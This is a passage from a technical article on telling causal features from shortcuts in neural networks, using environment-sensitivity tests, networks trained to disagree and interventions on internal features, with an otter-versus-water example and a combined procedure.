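Both of these methods train a new model, whereas researchers often want to examine one they already have. Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026), in *From Training to Deployment*, propose a test that needs only the model's outputs and data from at least three environments. They choose one environment as a reference. For an input feature j and another environment e, they replace each value of j with one drawn at random from the reference environment and record the average change in the output:

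sensitivity(j, e) = average |f(x with j replaced) − f(x)|

They then measure how much this varies between environments:

ratio(j) = variance of the sensitivities / (mean of the sensitivities)²

A ratio of zero is supposed to indicate a cause, and a positive ratio a shortcut. Vlontzos and colleagues prove this for linear models in which the environments shift the averages of the shortcuts but leave the distributions of the causes unchanged. The shifts also have to differ in size, because if two environments lie equally far from the reference in opposite directions, the ratio is zero for shortcuts too.

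The test's result depends almost entirely on its assumption about causes. For a linear model, the weight on feature j cancels out of the ratio, which then depends only on how the distribution of j differs between environments. The test therefore flags any feature whose distribution changes. In the toxin example, the dose is the cause and its spread differs between environments, so with a third such environment the test could label it a shortcut. ICP, by contrast, can use changes in the dose to identify it as a cause. Vlontzos and colleagues state this limitation and recommend checking that the suspected causes have stable averages.

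The results on real data are weak. In a study of bicycle hire, eight of the 12 input features counted as causes, so choosing seven at random would give an average precision of 67%. The best versions of the test reached 75%. Temperature was one of the eight causes, yet its average differed by at least 6 °C between environments, which violates the method's assumption. In a study of wine quality, precision was between 50% and 57%, compared with 55% for choosing at random.

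The test also concerns inputs such as temperature, not features inside a network. A researcher could adapt it by replacing the activation of an internal feature. The ratio might then help rank suspected features, as long as other evidence shows that the causes are equally common in every environment.

### Models that are made to disagree

A panel can also miss a cause because every network took the easier route. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, train several networks together and penalise them for relying on the same evidence. For each picture, a network's input gradient shows which small changes to the pixels would alter its prediction most. For two networks with input gradients u and v, the penalty is

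cos²(u, v) = (u·v)² / (‖u‖²·‖v‖²)

This is zero when the gradients are perpendicular, so the changes that most affect one network's prediction barely affect the other's. The networks must also predict the training labels accurately.

The penalty alone would be too easy to satisfy, because pictures have thousands of pixels and a network can respond to patterns that never occur in photographs without changing its prediction for any real one. Teney and colleagues therefore add a second penalty, which keeps each gradient close to the kinds of variation found in natural images. In a task of answering questions about pictures, they produced three networks that gave the same answers to most questions but relied on different parts of the picture.

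If one network trained on the river photographs uses water, the penalty pushes a second towards another cue, perhaps body shape. If the second network also succeeds, that would show that the photographs don't determine which cue matters, and that ordinary networks agreed because they tend to learn the easier one, but it wouldn't show which cue is causal. Teney and colleagues accept that choosing between the networks requires further information, such as expert knowledge or data from other conditions.

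Two networks can rely on different pixels and still use the same feature. For example, one might use water on the left of a picture and the other water on the right. Matching their internal features, or editing the photographs, would reveal that both use water.

### Intervening inside the model

Deleting the water feature tests only whether it affects the model's output. Repeating the experiment in twenty networks could show that all twenty use water, but not that water causes the label in the world.

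A researcher can also edit a photograph of an otter, replacing the river with a car park, and record the label a person gives, the activation of the water feature, and the network's score for "otter". If the person still writes "otter" while the activation and the score both fall, the network probably relies on something in the background that isn't a cause of the label. The researcher can then copy the original water activation back into the network while it processes the edited photograph. If the score recovers, the water feature probably accounts for the fall. If the score stays low, the network may have been responding to something else that the edit changed, such as reflections.

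Even this conclusion rests on assumptions. Lin and Liu argue in their 2026 position paper that researchers who make causal claims about a model's internals must disclose their identification assumptions, the conditions under which the evidence singles out the claimed mechanism. For the water experiment, these would include at least the following:

- The edited direction carries information about water and nothing else that later layers use. If it also carries some of the body shape, deleting it removes both.
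- The later layers respond normally to the altered activations. The stitching experiments showed how easily unfamiliar activations can produce a convincing label.
- No other feature takes over when the researcher deletes this one. Otherwise, a feature that the model normally uses could seem irrelevant.
- The photographs tested represent those that the claim is about.

Researchers can check some of these by deleting random directions of the same size, trying other directions in the same subspace, and measuring whether the altered activations fall within the normal range. Disclosure also lets readers compare results across a panel. If deleting the water feature has no effect in one network, readers need to know whether the experiment could have detected a backup feature before they count the result as a disagreement.

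### A combined procedure

These methods compensate for some of one another's weaknesses, so the order in which a researcher applies them matters. For the otter photographs, a reasonable procedure would be:

1. **Choose a panel with unrelated biases.** Use one collection with otters in water and beavers on land, and another with the reverse. On each, train two architectures with two objectives, which gives eight networks. Confirm before training that the biases really differ. If every network might take the easy route, add some that are trained to disagree.
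2. **Match the features.** Retrain the SAE on one network first, to see which features the tool finds reliably. Then compare the networks on photographs in which animal and background vary independently. Invariance-aware stitching can provide a second check that two networks respond to the same things.
3. **Subtract a null baseline.** Repeat the whole search with untrained versions of the eight networks, including any search over layers or sums of features. Only matches beyond that level count.
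4. **Vary the suspected shortcut.** Edit the photographs so that each animal appears with and without water, and record the change in each network's otter score. Inferred environments can suggest other cues to vary.
5. **Intervene in each model.** Delete the body and water features separately, compare the effects with those of random directions, and state the assumptions.
6. **Check on new environments.** Use photographs from sources that played no part in the earlier steps, such as night cameras outside otters' dens. Ask people for the labels, and test whether each feature predicts them in the same way everywhere.

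The choice of photographs in step 2 can determine the answer. Suppose 100 of 1,000 photographs show otters, and water appears in 95 of the otter photographs and 20 of the others. A feature that detects otter bodies perfectly and a feature that detects water perfectly would then have a correlation of 0.87. A threshold of 0.7 would match one network's body feature to another's water feature and count the pair as shared. If water appeared in half the otter photographs and half the others, the correlation would be zero.

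In step 4, averaging over the panel could hide the shortcut, because water has opposite effects in the two halves of the panel. If water raises the otter score by 30 points in four networks and lowers it by 30 in the other four, the average effect is zero, even though all eight rely on water. The researcher should therefore report the size and direction of the effect for each network.

The table gives the most likely meaning of each result, assuming that the matching and the interventions worked.

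| Found in | Relation to the label in new environments | Deleting it changes the otter score | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most networks | Stable | Yes | A cause of the label that the networks use, such as body shape |
| Most networks | Changes | Yes | A shared shortcut, such as water |
| Most networks | Stable | No | A possible cause that the networks represent but don't use, or for which they have a backup |
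| Most networks | Changes | No | A description of the scene that doesn't affect this label |
| One network | Stable | Yes | A cause that the other networks missed |
| One network | Changes | Yes | A shortcut peculiar to that network |

A feature in the first row could still consistently accompany the cause without being the cause. If every new source showed otters with wet fur, a wet-fur feature would pass the test as easily as a body-shape feature. To tell the two apart, the researcher would have to edit the fur or find photographs of dry otters. This is easy for otters because people can label the edited picture, but testing a molecule would require someone to make the altered compound and measure it.

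A researcher who used agreement as the filter would stop after step 3, keeping the first four rows, including the shortcut, and discarding the fifth. To find a cause like the one in the fifth row, steps 4 to 6 must also test at least some of the features that failed to match, perhaps those with the largest effect on the otter score in their own network.
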